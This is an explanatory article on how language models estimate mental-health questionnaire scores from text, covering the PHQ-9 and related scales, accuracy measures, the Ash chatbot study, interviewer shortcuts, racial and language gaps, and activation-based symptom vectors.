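# Scoring and Simulating Mental-Health Symptoms with Language Models: Risks, Ethics and Misuse

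## What symptom scores are and how language models produce them

A symptom score is a number for how severe a mental-health symptom or condition is. Doctors and researchers have long obtained these scores from questionnaires that people fill in themselves, or from interviews in which a clinician rates the person's answers. Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can now also estimate the score a person would have received, using that person's diary, chat log or interview transcript. When the person has not answered a questionnaire, the estimate is called an inferred score.

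One argument for inferred scores is that people often leave questionnaires unfinished. When Kroenke, Spitzer and Williams (2001), in *The PHQ-9*, tested what is now a standard depression questionnaire, 266 of the 3,890 primary care patients they invited started the forms but didn't complete them, often because the doctor's appointment came too soon. Internet studies lose people much faster. Tieleman, Bell and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-tuning LLMs for Passive Depression Severity Estimation from AI Mental Health Dialogue*, cite a median of 5.5 days before participants dropped out, and evidence that the more depressed leave earlier. They add that routine care misses many cases of depression. All of them work for Slingshot AI, which supplied the data from its mental-health chatbot, Ash, and has a commercial interest in scoring conversations. Zhang, Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *Text-Based Depression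 Estimation Using Machine Learning With Standard Labels*, call a psychiatrist's diagnosis the gold standard but say that a lack of clinical resources keeps it from wide use.

Scoring and simulating symptoms with language models raises three concerns. The score may be wrong. Even an accurate score may be unwelcome, because someone who writes a diary or messages a friend has not asked anyone to assess their depression. Whoever runs a model can also set the severity it displays, either by changing its internal numbers while it runs or by telling it to play a patient, like the simulated patients that *The Average Patient* (2026) compares with real survey respondents.

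### The questionnaires

People filling in the PHQ-9, the nine-item Patient Health Questionnaire, report how often nine problems have bothered them over the last two weeks:

- little interest or pleasure in doing things
- feeling down, depressed or hopeless
- sleeping badly or too much
- tiredness
- poor appetite or overeating
- feeling bad about oneself
- trouble concentrating
- moving or speaking noticeably slowly, or being unusually restless
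- thoughts of being better off dead or of self-harm

On the PHQ-9, "not at all" counts as 0, "several days" as 1, "more than half the days" as 2 and "nearly every day" as 3, so totals across the nine questions range from 0 to 27. A total of 0–4 means minimal depression, 5–9 mild, 10–14 moderate, 15–19 moderately severe and 20–27 severe. Kroenke and colleagues chose these boundaries partly because clinicians could remember them easily. Many researchers use the PHQ-8, which omits the question about death and self-harm and has a maximum score of 24.

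The GAD-7 is a similar form for anxiety, with seven items, the same two-week window and the same 0–3 answers. The Beck Depression Inventory-II (BDI-II) is longer, with 21 items and a maximum score of 63. Respondents choose among statements of rising severity instead of counting days. *Evaluating the Efficacy of AI-Based Interactive Assessments Using Large Language Models* (Jin, Hu and colleagues, 2026) used a short version in which the self-blame item runs from "I do not blame myself" (0) to "I blame myself for anything bad that happens" (3). Severity bands for the BDI-II differ between users. eRisk, a research competition in which teams have estimated people's BDI-II answers from their Reddit histories, uses 0–9 for minimal, 10–18 for mild, 19–29 for moderate and 30–63 for severe.

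Unlike these self-report forms, the Montgomery–Åsberg Depression Rating Scale (MADRS) is scored by a trained interviewer, who rates the patient on ten items from 0 to 6, for a total of up to 60. One item, apparent sadness, depends on how the patient looks and sounds, most of which is missing from a transcript. In *LLAMADRS*, Kebe, Girard and colleagues (2025) found that their model's average error was largest on this item.

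### Why a score is not a diagnosis

A PHQ-9 total gives every symptom the same weight. A newborn's parent might sleep badly, feel tired and eat poorly nearly every day, and have trouble concentrating on several days. These symptoms add up to 10, the usual screening cut-off. But the questionnaire's rule for major depression requires at least five symptoms on more than half the days (thoughts of death count at any frequency), including low mood or loss of interest. The parent has only three symptoms that often, and neither low mood nor loss of interest is among them. Someone else could score 10 and meet the rule, with low mood and four other symptoms at 2 points each. Even then, a clinician must rule out physical causes, normal bereavement and a past manic episode before diagnosing major depression.

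Kroenke and colleagues had mental health professionals interview 580 patients without seeing their scores. Of the 103 patients who scored 10 or more, 36 had major depression, 34 had another depressive disorder and 33 had no depressive disorder.

Screening sorts a group into people who need further assessment and people who probably do not, so a high total is a reason to look more closely. Diagnosis is that further assessment. Monitoring follows one person over time, so the score has to change when the person's condition does. Clinicians generally treat a 5-point change on the PHQ-9 as meaningful, and Tieleman and colleagues concede that their model's average error is close to that size. A model with an error that large could still detect the change if its error for each person stayed the same, so monitoring needs its own test, with repeated scores from the same people. Researchers are usually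 interested in group averages, where random errors largely cancel out but errors that consistently favour one group do not.

*Evaluation of the Teaching Recovery Techniques community-based intervention for unaccompanied refugee youth*, a Swedish trial with young refugees, describes the PHQ-9 as a tool for screening, diagnosing, monitoring and measuring severity. Decades of separate studies support these uses, but an inferred score is not validated for them just because it uses the same 0–27 scale.

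### Prompting a model to fill in the questionnaire

The simplest route from text to score is to give a model the text and the questionnaire. Lin (2026), in *Language-model ratings of depression reflect the rater more than the patient*, did this with 11 openly available models and 189 interview transcripts. Each prompt contained a transcript, an instruction and one PHQ-8 item, and most versions asked for a single digit or letter in reply. Lin then looked at how probable the model made each possible answer. Suppose the probabilities for 0, 1, 2 and 3 are 0.1, 0.2, 0.4 and 0.3. One can take the likeliest answer, which is 2, or the average weighted by probability:

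0 × 0.1 + 1 × 0.2 + 2 × 0.4 + 3 × 0.3 = 1.9

Adding up the eight items gives the total.

Other researchers have used different setups. Rosenman, Wolf and Hendler (2024), in *LLM Questionnaire Completion for Automatic Psychiatric Assessment*, had a language model impersonate the interviewee, then fed its answers into a separate statistical model that predicted the depression score. Kebe and colleagues had their model support each MADRS rating with a justification and quotations from the interview. Jin and colleagues had ChatGPT ask people the questions and score their replies.

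The difficulty is easiest to see with an example. Here is an invented diary entry:

> Awake at four again, third night this week. Rang in sick because I couldn't face the office. Half a slice of toast for dinner. Choir was tonight and I didn't go, I haven't been for a month. I'm useless lately.

The table gives two defensible sets of PHQ-9 answers that a model could produce. The cautious answers score only what the diarist reports and mark everything else "not at all". The generous answers also count every hint of a symptom.

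| PHQ-9 item | What the diarist wrote | Cautious | Generous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interest or pleasure | A month without choir, no reason given | 1 | 2 |
| Down, depressed, hopeless | Nothing direct; "couldn't face the office" | 0 | 2 |
| Sleep | Awake at four, three nights this week | 1 | 2 |
| Tiredness | Nothing | 0 | 2 |
| Appetite | Half a slice of toast, one evening | 0 | 1 |
| Feeling bad about oneself | "I'm useless lately" | 1 | 2 |
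| Concentration | Nothing | 0 | 1 |
| Slowed down or restless | Nothing | 0 | 0 |
| Thoughts of death or self-harm | Nothing | 0 | 0 |
| **Total** | | **3** | **12** |

A total of 3 indicates minimal depression, while 12 indicates moderate depression and is over the cut-off. Even sleep, the best-documented symptom, takes some guessing, because the item covers two weeks, the diarist mentions only three nights in one of them, and "again" is ambiguous. For tiredness and concentration, the model can rely only on which symptoms usually occur together. The zero for thoughts of death needs the most caution, because both readings include it without any evidence.

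Whoever writes the prompt chooses between these readings, knowingly or not. One of Lin's instructions was to rate any symptom the interview did not cover as "Not at all". This instruction cut the share of people scoring 10 or more by a median of 27 percentage points compared with the other wordings.

A system can also leave an item unscored when the text gives no evidence for it. Manduru and Domeniconi (2026), in *From Relevant Posts to Attributable Spans*, argue that a lack of evidence about a symptom does not show that the symptom is absent. Their system scores a BDI-II item only if it finds a first-person passage to support the score, and otherwise marks the item "unobserved" so that a clinician can ask about it. However, an incomplete questionnaire has no proper total and fits no severity band. *EDA* (2026), a system for analysing depression from interviews, likewise leaves unsupported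 PHQ-9 items unfilled. It keeps a separate record of explicit denials, such as "I've been sleeping fine", which are evidence for a score of zero.

*DS@GT ARC at eRisk 2026* (2026), a competition entry, can fill in an unassessed symptom from three related ones, weighted 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. If those three score 3, 2 and 1, the missing symptom gets 2.3. This may well improve the total score, because depressive symptoms tend to occur together, but the 2.3 is not based on any evidence about that symptom in that person.

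Some sentences that look relevant are not about the writer. Manduru and Domeniconi report that their model treated "they get really violent" as a sign of the user's own agitation, but the user, who worked at a clinic, was describing children there.

### Scores without a questionnaire

Fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on a particular task, can produce a model that predicts the total score without scoring each item. A language model normally ends in a layer that turns its internal numbers into probabilities for the next word. Tieleman and colleagues replaced that layer in Qwen 3.5 27B, an openly available model, with a "regression head", which outputs a single number, the PHQ-9 total. They trained the model on the first-week conversations of 3,111 Ash users who had filled in a PHQ-9 before they began chatting, adjusting it to reduce the squared difference between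 its output and the real total. Low scores were rare, since 82% of the users in the study had a total of 10 or more, so the team added conversations from people without a questionnaire score. In place of real scores, they used estimates from Anthropic's model Claude and from earlier versions of their own model. This brought the training set to 5,524 users.

A model of this kind outputs only a total, without item scores or reasons. The total still covers concentration when the diarist never mentions it, but nobody can look up how the model handled the gap. In effect, it has learned what total to expect from people who write in a certain way.

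Researchers can also calculate symptom measures from a model's activations, the internal numbers that represent the text it is processing. In *Interpretable Symptom Vectors for Depression in a Large Language Model*, Zhu, Subramanian and colleagues (2026) ran 51 symptom descriptions from clinical instruments through Google's Gemma-3-27B and averaged the activations separately for mood, bodily symptoms and suicidality. Each average is a list of 5,376 numbers, which can be pictured as a direction in a space with that many dimensions. Comparing a new passage's activations with the three directions gives three coefficients, one per group of symptoms. Converting these coefficients to PHQ-9 points would require data from people whose PHQ-9 scores are already known.

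### Elicited and naturalistic language

How much a model has to guess depends on why the text was produced. People produce elicited language in answer to assessment questions, so when an interviewer asks about sleep, the transcript contains an answer about sleep. They write naturalistic language, such as diary entries, text messages and social media posts, for other purposes.

The difference also matters for judging a study. Li, Hussain and colleagues (2025), in *"Mirror" Large Language Model Evaluations of Depression are Criterion Contaminated*, use the word "mirror" for tests in which a model predicts a score from answers to the same questions that produced the score. They argue that success on such a test shows that the model can act as a second rater of an interview. It remains open whether the model can recognise depression in other language. To compare the two kinds of language, they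 gave 110 people at a university both a life-history interview and ten structured questions about depression. The life-history interview still touched on sleep, eating and mental health, so the distinction is not sharp in practice. Conversations with Ash, a mental-health chatbot, also fall in between, because no clinician is asking the questions but people come to talk about how they feel.

Tieleman and colleagues point out that elicited language usually comes with a symptom score, so an automated estimate mostly duplicates that score. Automated estimates would be most useful for naturalistic text, where the evidence is also most limited.

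### Measures of accuracy

Mean absolute error is the average size of the difference between the model's score and the reference score. If three people score 4, 12 and 20 on the PHQ-9 and the model estimates 7, 10 and 16, the errors are 3, 2 and 4 points, so the mean absolute error is 3. This average doesn't show the direction of the errors. In this example, the model scores the mildest case too high and the most severe case too low.

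Correlation, written *r*, measures how closely two sets of numbers rise and fall together. It ranges from −1 to 1, and 0 means no linear relation. If three people's real scores are 4, 12 and 20, estimates of 9, 17 and 25 correlate perfectly with them, although every estimate is 5 points too high.

AUC is the chance that a model ranks a random case above a random non-case, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. If two depressed people score 14 and 9, and two people without depression score 11 and 5, the depressed person scores higher in three of the four possible pairs, so the AUC is 0.75. AUC does not depend on where the cut-off lies, though the cut-off can matter a great deal. Lin found two models with AUCs of 0.81 and 0.80 in their typical set-ups. Out of 100 people, the first would flag 24 and the second would flag 80.

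Sensitivity is the share of true cases that a test flags, and specificity is the share of non-cases that it does not flag. Jin and colleagues tested their ChatGPT interview on 28 people with a diagnosis of depression and 87 without one. It flagged 25 of the 28, a sensitivity of 89%, and did not flag 77 of the 87, a specificity of 89%.

The base rate is the share of the group that has the condition, 24% in that study. The interview flagged 35 people, and 25 of them had depression, which gives a positive predictive value of 71%. In the PHQ-9 study by Kroenke and colleagues, sensitivity and specificity at the cut-off of 10 were almost the same, at 88% each. But only 7% of those patients had major depression, so only 35% of those who scored 10 or more had it.

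## Testing whether a score measures a person's symptoms

Correlation and average error compare two numbers for each person, but they don't show whether the model's number came from the person's symptoms, the interviewer's questions, or just the typical score in the group the model learned from. Telling these apart requires checking the errors at each level of severity, repeated scores from the same person, the quality of the questionnaire answers, the words the model relied on, and results for people unlike those in the training data. The study of the Ash chatbot by Tieleman and colleagues is a good place to start because it is large and close to the way a company would use such scores.

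### The Ash study

Slingshot AI collected 4,976 PHQ-9 questionnaires from people who were about to have their first conversation with Ash. Tieleman and colleagues kept the 3,953 people who then exchanged at least 10 messages with it in their first week; the median was 80 messages. They trained the model on 3,111 of these users, used another 420 to choose between versions of it, and held back the remaining 422 for the final test, because a good result on users from the training set might only mean that the model had memorised their examples.

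For the 422 test users, the estimates were off by 3.98 points on average, had a correlation of 0.67 with the real totals, and had an AUC of 0.88 at the cut-off of 10. Tieleman and colleagues list earlier studies of Facebook posts and text messages with correlations of 0.29 to 0.39, so conversations with a mental-health chatbot probably contain much more information about depression than those sources do. The correlation of 0.87 that researchers at University College London obtained from written narratives is near a best case.

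An error of 3.98 points can be compared with the error of a guess that ignores the conversation. The average PHQ-9 total among these users was about 16, with a standard deviation of 6.37. If the totals were roughly normally distributed, guessing 16 for everyone would be off by about 5 points on average, so using a week of conversation reduced the error by about one point.

The results at the cut-off need a similar comparison. The model flagged 92% of the users who scored 10 or more and left 64% of the others unflagged. Of the people it flagged, 91% had scored 10 or more. But 80% of all test users had scored that high, so flagging everyone would have been right 80% of the time. The 91% figure would be lower in a group where depression is less common.

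Inferred scores are meant mainly for people who skip questionnaires, but every user in this study filled in a PHQ-9 and then kept talking to Ash. The PHQ-9 asks about the two weeks before the first conversation, while the model uses data from the week after it, so some of the apparent errors may be real changes in mood.

All seven authors hold equity in their employer, Slingshot AI, which also paid for the study. The company keeps its code private and withholds the transcripts to protect users, so outside researchers can't rerun the analysis. Tieleman and colleagues did publish a breakdown by severity, which shows much weaker results than the averages do.

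### Errors at the top and bottom of the scale

| Real PHQ-9 total | Test users | Estimate in the right band | Average error in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–4, minimal | 29 | 1 (3%) | 6.4 |
| 5–9, mild | 54 | 31 (57%) | 3.1 |
| 10–14, moderate | 92 | 46 (50%) | 3.4 |
| 15–19, moderately severe | 120 | 54 (45%) | 3.1 |
| 20–27, severe | 127 | 51 (40%) | 5.0 |

The model put only one of the 29 users with minimal symptoms in the minimal band. It rated 18 of them as mild and ten as moderate or worse. Of the 127 users with severe symptoms, it rated 56 as moderately severe and 20 as moderate or mild. Twenty-nine people are too few for a precise percentage, but the model clearly tended to overestimate low scores and underestimate high ones.

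Part of the cause is how the model learns. Suppose a hundred people write in much the same way, and their real totals range from 8 to 24 with an average of 16. Estimating 16 for all of them gives the smallest squared error. The less the text reveals, the closer the best estimate moves to the group average, which is high among Ash users. The extra low-scoring training examples reduced the problem, and so did giving rare scores more weight. When Tieleman and colleagues counted the five bands equally, the average error fell from 4.67 to 4.22 points. One could also stretch the estimates back out towards the ends of the scale, but this would increase the random errors too.

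AUC depends only on the order of the scores, so it does not show whether a model pulls them toward the middle. If a model turns real totals of 2, 12 and 25 into 9, 14 and 19, its AUC is perfect at any cut-off, even though the person with hardly any symptoms gets a 9.

Tieleman and colleagues argue that their results support monitoring by severity band, since 88% of the estimates were within one band of the right one. That standard is lenient for this sample because 339 of the 422 test users were in the top three bands. Rating everyone "moderately severe" would be within one band for 80% of them.

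### Change over time

Monitoring depends on differences between scores, and each user in the Ash study had only one questionnaire total to compare with. A rough calculation shows what could go wrong. If errors follow a normal distribution centred on zero, their standard deviation is about 1.25 times the mean absolute error:

1.25 × 3.98 ≈ 5 points

To measure change, one subtracts the first estimate from the second, and each has its own error. If the two errors are independent, the standard deviation of the difference is

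√(5² + 5²) ≈ 7 points

If a person's depression has not changed, there is therefore a 48% chance that the two estimates will differ by 5 points or more, a change that clinicians treat as meaningful. If the person has got worse by 5 points, there is about a 24% chance that the second estimate will be no higher than the first.

The two errors may well be correlated, though, and any part of the error that is the same in both of a person's scores cancels when one score is subtracted from the other. If the correlation is ρ, the standard deviation of the difference is 5 × √(2 × (1 − ρ)).

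| Correlation between one person's errors | Standard deviation of the difference | Chance of a false change of 5 points or more |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7.1 | 48% |
| 0.5 | 5.0 | 32% |
| 0.8 | 3.2 | 11% |

At 0.8, the model might be a useful warning system. At 0, it would raise a false alarm or a false hope about half the time. One questionnaire per person is not enough to show which value is closer to the truth.

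Steady estimates don't prove that a model is accurate either. Suppose a person's real total rises from 8 to 18, and the model gives 13 both times because its estimates reflect lasting circumstances, such as a divorce or an old diagnosis. The errors are +5 and −5, and the model has missed the whole deterioration. The pull towards the middle of the scale could also shrink real changes. Tieleman and colleagues agree that the model needs to be tested against real changes in the same people before anyone uses it for alerts.

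### Wrong answers on the questionnaire

When the model and the questionnaire disagree, the model may sometimes be right, because people tick boxes carelessly or would rather not admit to a symptom. To see how often the questionnaire was wrong, Tieleman and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.8 the transcripts and PHQ-9 answers of 750 training users and asked it to look for evidence for and against each score.

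Claude marked 10.1% of the scores as contradicted by the conversation. The share was 2.8% in the moderate band and 33.3% in the minimal band, where the scoring model also does worst. Of the 750 users, 7.1% gave the same answer to all nine questions. A quarter of users in the minimal band answered "not at all" to every question.

Some of these questionnaires are surely wrong, but the audit can't establish how many. A person without symptoms should answer "not at all" to every question, so those answers alone don't prove an error. The auditor was also a language model. If language models tend to infer more depression from a conversation than people report, the auditing and scoring models share that tendency, and their agreement is weak evidence against the questionnaire. The audit covered only training users, so it doesn't show how many of the 422 test scores were faulty.

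Researchers can avoid self-report by using clinicians' diagnoses as the reference. In the meta-analysis by Zhang and colleagues, which pooled 15 models from 11 studies, the correlation was 0.69 for models that used diagnoses and 0.50 for models that used self-report. Diagnoses may be more reliable, but the task in those studies may also have been easier. For six of the eight models that used diagnoses, between 50% and 55% of participants had depression, which suggests that the researchers recruited patients and healthy volunteers in roughly equal numbers. The median sample was 110 people, and results varied so much that Zhang and colleagues would expect the correlation in a new study to fall between 0.14 and 0.85.

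### Shortcuts

A model can also get the right answer from the wrong part of the text. The best-known example involves DAIC-WOZ, a collection of 189 English interviews that researchers often use to test depression models. The interviewer is an animated character called Ellie. A hidden person listens to the participant and chooses Ellie's lines from a set of 191.

Burdisso, Reyes-Ramírez and colleagues (2024), in *DAIC-WOZ*, trained some models to identify depressed people from the participants' answers alone and others to do so from Ellie's lines alone. They measured performance with F1, which combines sensitivity with positive predictive value and ranges from 0 to 1. Their best model scored 0.85 with only the answers and 0.88 with only Ellie's lines. A second type of model also did better with Ellie's lines, scoring 0.84 compared with 0.72 for the answers.

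Ellie's follow-up questions explain this result. When a participant mentioned a past diagnosis, Ellie often asked about it, for example whether the person still went to therapy, so the question alone revealed the diagnosis. These questions mostly come late in the interview. When Burdisso and colleagues trained the second type of model on Ellie's lines from the second half of the interviews, its F1 stayed at 0.84, but it fell to 0.60 when they used the first half.

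*When Consistency Becomes Bias* (Watawana, Burdisso and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiment on three collections of interviews. One of them, ANDROIDS, contains interviews with 116 Italian speakers, about half of them diagnosed with depression by clinicians. On these interviews, a model given only the interviewer's words scored 0.98, while the same type of model given only the participants' words scored 0.79.

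These high scores come from data that the researchers also used to develop the models. Results on separate test interviews were lower and mixed. On DAIC-WOZ, the same type of model scored 0.53 using the interviewer's words and 0.68 using the participants' words. On E-DAIC, an extended version with an automated Ellie, it scored 0.56 using the interviewer's words and 0.40 using the participants' words. The shortcut therefore does not always work on new interviews, and a model that depends on it may fail there.

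Tieleman and colleagues cite Burdisso and colleagues on a weakness of earlier research. Yet their model receives Ash's replies along with the user's messages, and they report no test with the user's messages alone. Ash might suggest a crisis line to people who sound desperate, and the scoring model could learn to rely on that suggestion. An update to the chatbot might then shift everyone's scores. Anyone assessing the model should ask for results from the users' messages alone, and ask whether Ash had access to the PHQ-9 answers when it replied.

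### Repeated runs and reworded prompts

A model should give the same text the same score each time. According to *A Survey of Large Language Models for Perception and Measurement* (2026), language models often don't, even when the user turns off the deliberate randomness in their output. The agreement between repeated runs is frequently below 0.70, while psychological tests should reach 0.90. A model with a regression head, like the one for Ash, has less of this problem because it doesn't write out an answer word by word, though a consistent score can still be wrong.

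Transcribing speech adds another source of variation. *Can We Trust LLMs for Mental Health Screening?* (2026) describes a sensible test, which is to score each interview three times and then compare the scores from an accurate transcript with those from an automatic one. Automatic transcripts can be poor. Those that Watawana and colleagues made for E-DAIC had an error rate of about 15% for the participants' words. In one of them, Ellie's lines include "Thanks for watching!", which the software presumably added.

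The content of the questions in the prompt also matters. Lee, Han and Woo (2026), in *Interpretable depression assessment using a large language model*, had a model rate each DAIC-WOZ interview on 23 features, such as sleep problems, negative tone and catastrophising, and then combined the ratings into an estimated PHQ-8 total. On 46 test interviews, the average error was 2.91 points, compared with 3.46 for the best earlier model that they cite. When, as a control, they replaced the questions about these features with ten unrelated to depression, the error rose to 5.12.

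Rewording the prompt raised the error from 2.91 to 3.22, and ten runs with some randomness gave errors between 2.85 and 3.45. Lee and colleagues reasonably call their method robust because it still beat the earlier models each time, but a single rewording removed more than half of its lead. There is little reason to trust a ranking of models based on one prompt and 46 people. Average error can also hide what happens at a cut-off, where a single instruction made a large difference in Lin's study.

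### Symptoms that the text does not mention

An accurate total score may be the sum of inaccurate item scores. In *Leveraging large language models for automated depression screening*, Teferra, Perivolaris and colleagues (2025) had seven models fill in the PHQ-8 from 100 DAIC-WOZ interviews. The best model, GPT-4o, matched the participant's answer to an item only 49% of the time.

Ganesan, Eijsbroek and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining GPTs' Schema of Depression*, examined how GPT-4 and GPT-5 arrive at their item scores. They used short essays by 955 people in Britain and the United States, who had described whether they had been depressed over the last two weeks and then filled in the PHQ-9. The models first scored the symptoms that the essay mentioned and then estimated the rest. For a subsample of 209 essays, GPT-4's totals had a correlation of 0.70 with the questionnaires and GPT-5's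 had one of 0.68. (Two members of the team co-founded a company that uses language to diagnose mental-health problems.)

GPT-4 found an explicit mention of only about a quarter of the symptoms, even though people's essays about their own depression are close to ideal material. Low mood came up in 96% of the essays, sleep in 11%, and thoughts of death or self-harm in 6%. GPT-4 inferred the scores for unmentioned symptoms mostly from low mood and loss of interest. One person wrote about feeling overwhelmed by domestic and financial responsibilities, and GPT-4 gave 1 point for sleep problems on the grounds that stress may affect sleep.

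Ganesan and colleagues call assumptions about which symptoms go together a "schema". They inferred GPT-4's schema from how strongly its scores for each pair of symptoms rose and fell together, and compared it with the same pattern in the participants' own answers. The two patterns were similar for seven of the nine symptoms. GPT-4's scores linked unusually slow or restless movement too closely to the other symptoms, and suicidal thoughts too loosely.

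The result for suicidal thoughts has the most serious consequences. GPT-4's scores for this item correlated at 0.75 with people's own answers when it found an explicit mention, but at only 0.21 when it had to infer the score. About 40% of the participants reported such thoughts on at least several days, but GPT-4 scored only 12% above 0. So a 0 from the model often means only that the person didn't mention the subject.

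Giving low mood more weight in the estimate of suicidal thoughts would not solve this, because many people with low mood have no such thoughts and the model would score them too high. The only reliable way to find out whether someone has suicidal thoughts is to ask them. A model that outputs only a total gives no score for this item, although Ash users reported suicidal thoughts in 61% of their questionnaires.

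GPT-4 also rarely gave the highest scores. On the PHQ-9, 35% of participants said they were tired nearly every day, but GPT-4 gave that answer for fewer than 1%. Nobody had trained it on these scores, so the tendency to score towards the middle is not limited to fine-tuned models like the one for Ash.

### Race, language and culture

A model can look accurate on average across a whole sample but hardly work for one group within it. In *Key language markers of depression on social media depend on race*, Rai, Stade and colleagues (2024) studied 868 Facebook users in the United States, half of them Black and half White. The two groups were similar in age and gender. The researchers trained a model on the White participants' posts to predict PHQ-9 totals. Its predictions had a correlation with the real totals of 0.39 for White participants and 0.13 for Black participants.

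A model trained only on Black people's posts also reached just 0.13 for Black participants. The cues to depression seem to differ between Black and White participants. White participants with more severe depression used words like "I" and "me" more often, as many earlier studies had found, while Black participants used them about equally at every level of severity. Rai and colleagues did not separate dialect from race, so their results do not show how much dialect contributes.

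De Freitas (2024), in *Do “Black individuals” really display no linguistic markers of depression?*, objected that Facebook is very public. People who face discrimination may keep their distress for more private settings, where a model might detect it. If so, private chatbot conversations could work better for Black users than Facebook posts do. Newer models might also do better than the word counts and older language model that Rai and colleagues used. Both possibilities would be easy to check with enough data, but Tieleman and colleagues report no results by race, age or gender, though they write that using the model on whole populations would require them.

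Tests in different languages have found smaller gaps. *Using Large Language Models to Measure Symptom Severity in Patients At Risk* (2025), a study of people at risk of schizophrenia, applied an English prompt to interviews mostly in Spanish or Korean. The model's total scores correlated with the real ones at 0.54 for structured interviews and 0.53 for open ones, which the researchers considered comparable to their results in English. The model scored depression and anxiety, among other symptoms, too low in the Spanish interviews, as it did in the English ones.

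*Language Shapes Mental Health Evaluations in Large Language Models* (2026) compared English and Chinese inputs. GPT-4o and the Chinese model Qwen3 both chose the right severity level less than half the time in each language. GPT-4o was right for 44.6% of the English inputs and 43.3% of the Chinese ones, and Qwen3 for 44.7% and 41.7%. Both models overestimated severity more often than they underestimated it, but underestimates were more common with Chinese inputs, rising from 18.5% to 21.7% for GPT-4o and from 12.4% to 15.4% for Qwen3. These differences are modest, but they matter because underestimating severity can leave people without help.

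Testing a score on translated posts can miss cultural differences in how people describe their symptoms. *Large Language Models for Mental Health* (2026) points out that earlier multilingual studies had not used datasets that originated in other languages. A translated post still describes distress the way its English-speaking author did, while people in other cultures may talk about depression more through bodily complaints, such as pain or tiredness. In *Somatic in the East, Psychological in the West?* (2025), researchers asked several models which symptoms people from different cultures would have. The models ranked symptoms in much the same order for each culture, and prompting them in the local language helped only partly. A model that uses one fixed ranking to fill in missing symptoms will probably do worst for people whose depression does not follow that ranking.

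### Other diagnoses

Many studies compare people who have depression with people who have no mental-health problem. Clinicians often face the harder question of whether someone has depression or something else.

*Automated voice- and text-based classification of neuropsychiatric conditions in a multidiagnostic setting* (Hansen, Rocca and colleagues, 2023) tested both tasks with recordings of 420 Danish speakers. Of these, 67 had major depression, 106 had schizophrenia, 46 were autistic, and the rest were healthy controls. They all described short films of moving triangles, so everyone spoke about the same subject, and it was unrelated to symptoms. The contrast between the depressed group and its controls was extreme, with averages of 22.5 and 1.6 on a clinician-rated depression scale.

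When models had to distinguish one diagnosis from healthy controls, the best had F1 scores of 0.67 to 0.92 for depression and 0.71 to 0.83 for schizophrenia. When they had to choose among all four groups, the ranges fell to 0.57 to 0.75 for depression and 0.15 to 0.66 for schizophrenia. Some of this drop is unavoidable because choosing among four options is harder than choosing between two. The test set also had only 36 people. But the best text model diagnosed depression and schizophrenia too often and autism only rarely. Hansen and colleagues suggest that models trained on a single diagnosis may learn signs of being unwell in general.

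Their models are older and smaller than those in the Ash study, and the triangle task gave people little reason to mention their symptoms. The problem remains for newer models, though, because poor sleep, tiredness and trouble concentrating occur in many conditions. A high inferred score, like a high PHQ-9 total, could reflect anxiety, grief or a physical illness. An evaluation should therefore include people with other conditions and report how many of them the model flags as depressed.

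### "Questionnaires are imperfect too"

Supporters of inferred scores can fairly object that all these tests rely on an imperfect measure. In the study by Ganesan and colleagues, two psychology experts also scored 209 of the essays. Their scores had a correlation of 0.83 with each other, but an average correlation of only 0.68 with the writers' own PHQ-9 totals. GPT-4's scores had a correlation of 0.70 with those totals. It would be unreasonable to demand that a model match the questionnaire more closely than experts can with the same text.

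But random mistakes on the questionnaire can explain only part of a model's error. Suppose that 80% of the variation in PHQ-9 totals reflects real differences between people and the rest is chance. A perfect model would then have a correlation of √0.8 ≈ 0.89 with the totals. For a perfect model to reach only 0.67, the correlation in the Ash study, chance would have to account for about 55% of the variation (1 − 0.67² ≈ 0.55). That is hard to believe, given how well the PHQ-9 separated cases from non-cases in the study by Kroenke and colleagues.

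However, the model learns consistent mistakes in people's answers. If men tend to play down low mood on the PHQ-9, a model trained on their answers will tend to score men too low. Teferra and colleagues say they do not expect language models to overcome the subjectivity of self-report.

GPT-4's agreement with the experts is also limited evidence that its scores measure the writers' symptoms, because GPT-4 and the experts all worked from the same essays. On suicidal thoughts, GPT-4's scores had a correlation of 0.63 with the experts' scores but only 0.31 with the writers' own answers, and the experts' scores had a correlation of 0.30 with those answers. The writers had reported something on the questionnaire that they left out of their essays. For this item, the flaws of the PHQ-9 don't justify replacing it with an inferred score.

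A developer who claims that a model is more accurate than the questionnaire needs a third measure to decide between them. Clinicians who have seen neither score could interview the people whose two scores differ most. The model must not receive the transcripts of those interviews, or this would be another of the "mirror" tests that Li and colleagues criticise.

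## Reading and changing symptom severity inside a model

The tests so far compare a model's score with some other measure. Researchers who run an openly available model themselves can also examine the numbers it computes to produce a score, which might show what the score depends on. They can also change those numbers so that the same text gets a different score.

### Activations

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a long list of numbers. The lists then pass through the model's layers. The Gemma model that Zhu and colleagues studied has 62 layers. Each layer adjusts every token's list using the tokens that came before it, so the list for "down" differs between "I feel down" and "I sat down". The model predicts the next word from the final token's list.

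A model's activations are lists of numbers, one for each token at each layer. To describe a whole passage, researchers often average the lists for all its tokens at one layer. They look for a direction along which passages with some property, such as sadness, lie further out than passages without it. A passage's position along that direction is a readout of the property. To steer the model, researchers add a multiple of the direction to the activations while the model runs. If the direction represents the property well, the model responds as though the text had more of it.

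The same calculation can be used both to read a model's internal state and to change it. In *Latent Structure of Affective Representations in Large Language Models* (2026), researchers trained simple classifiers on a model's activations to distinguish pairs of emotions. Each classifier is a list of weights, and scaling that list to a length of 1 gave a steering direction with no further training.

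### Vectors for three groups of symptoms

Zhu and colleagues read activations without steering them. A psychiatrist on the team sorted their 51 symptom descriptions into 19 about mood, 24 about bodily symptoms and 8 about suicidality, and a second psychiatrist checked the result. The mood group also covers guilt and poor concentration. The team then chose layer 21, where the three groups were furthest apart relative to the spread within each group.

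For each group, the vector *v* is the average of the layer-21 activations of all tokens in that group's descriptions. To score a new passage, the researchers take the passage's own average, *c*, and find the mixture of the three vectors that comes closest to it:

c ≈ β₁ × v(mood) + β₂ × v(bodily) + β₃ × v(suicidality)

The three β values are the passage's coefficients. If *V* is a matrix with the three vectors as its rows, the solution is

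β = G⁺ V c, where G = V Vᵀ

*G* is the overlap matrix. Each entry is calculated by multiplying two of the vectors number by number and adding up the products, and it is large when two long vectors point in much the same direction. Multiplying by *G*⁺, the pseudoinverse of *G*, divides up what the vectors share. Without this step, a generally gloomy passage would score high on all three.

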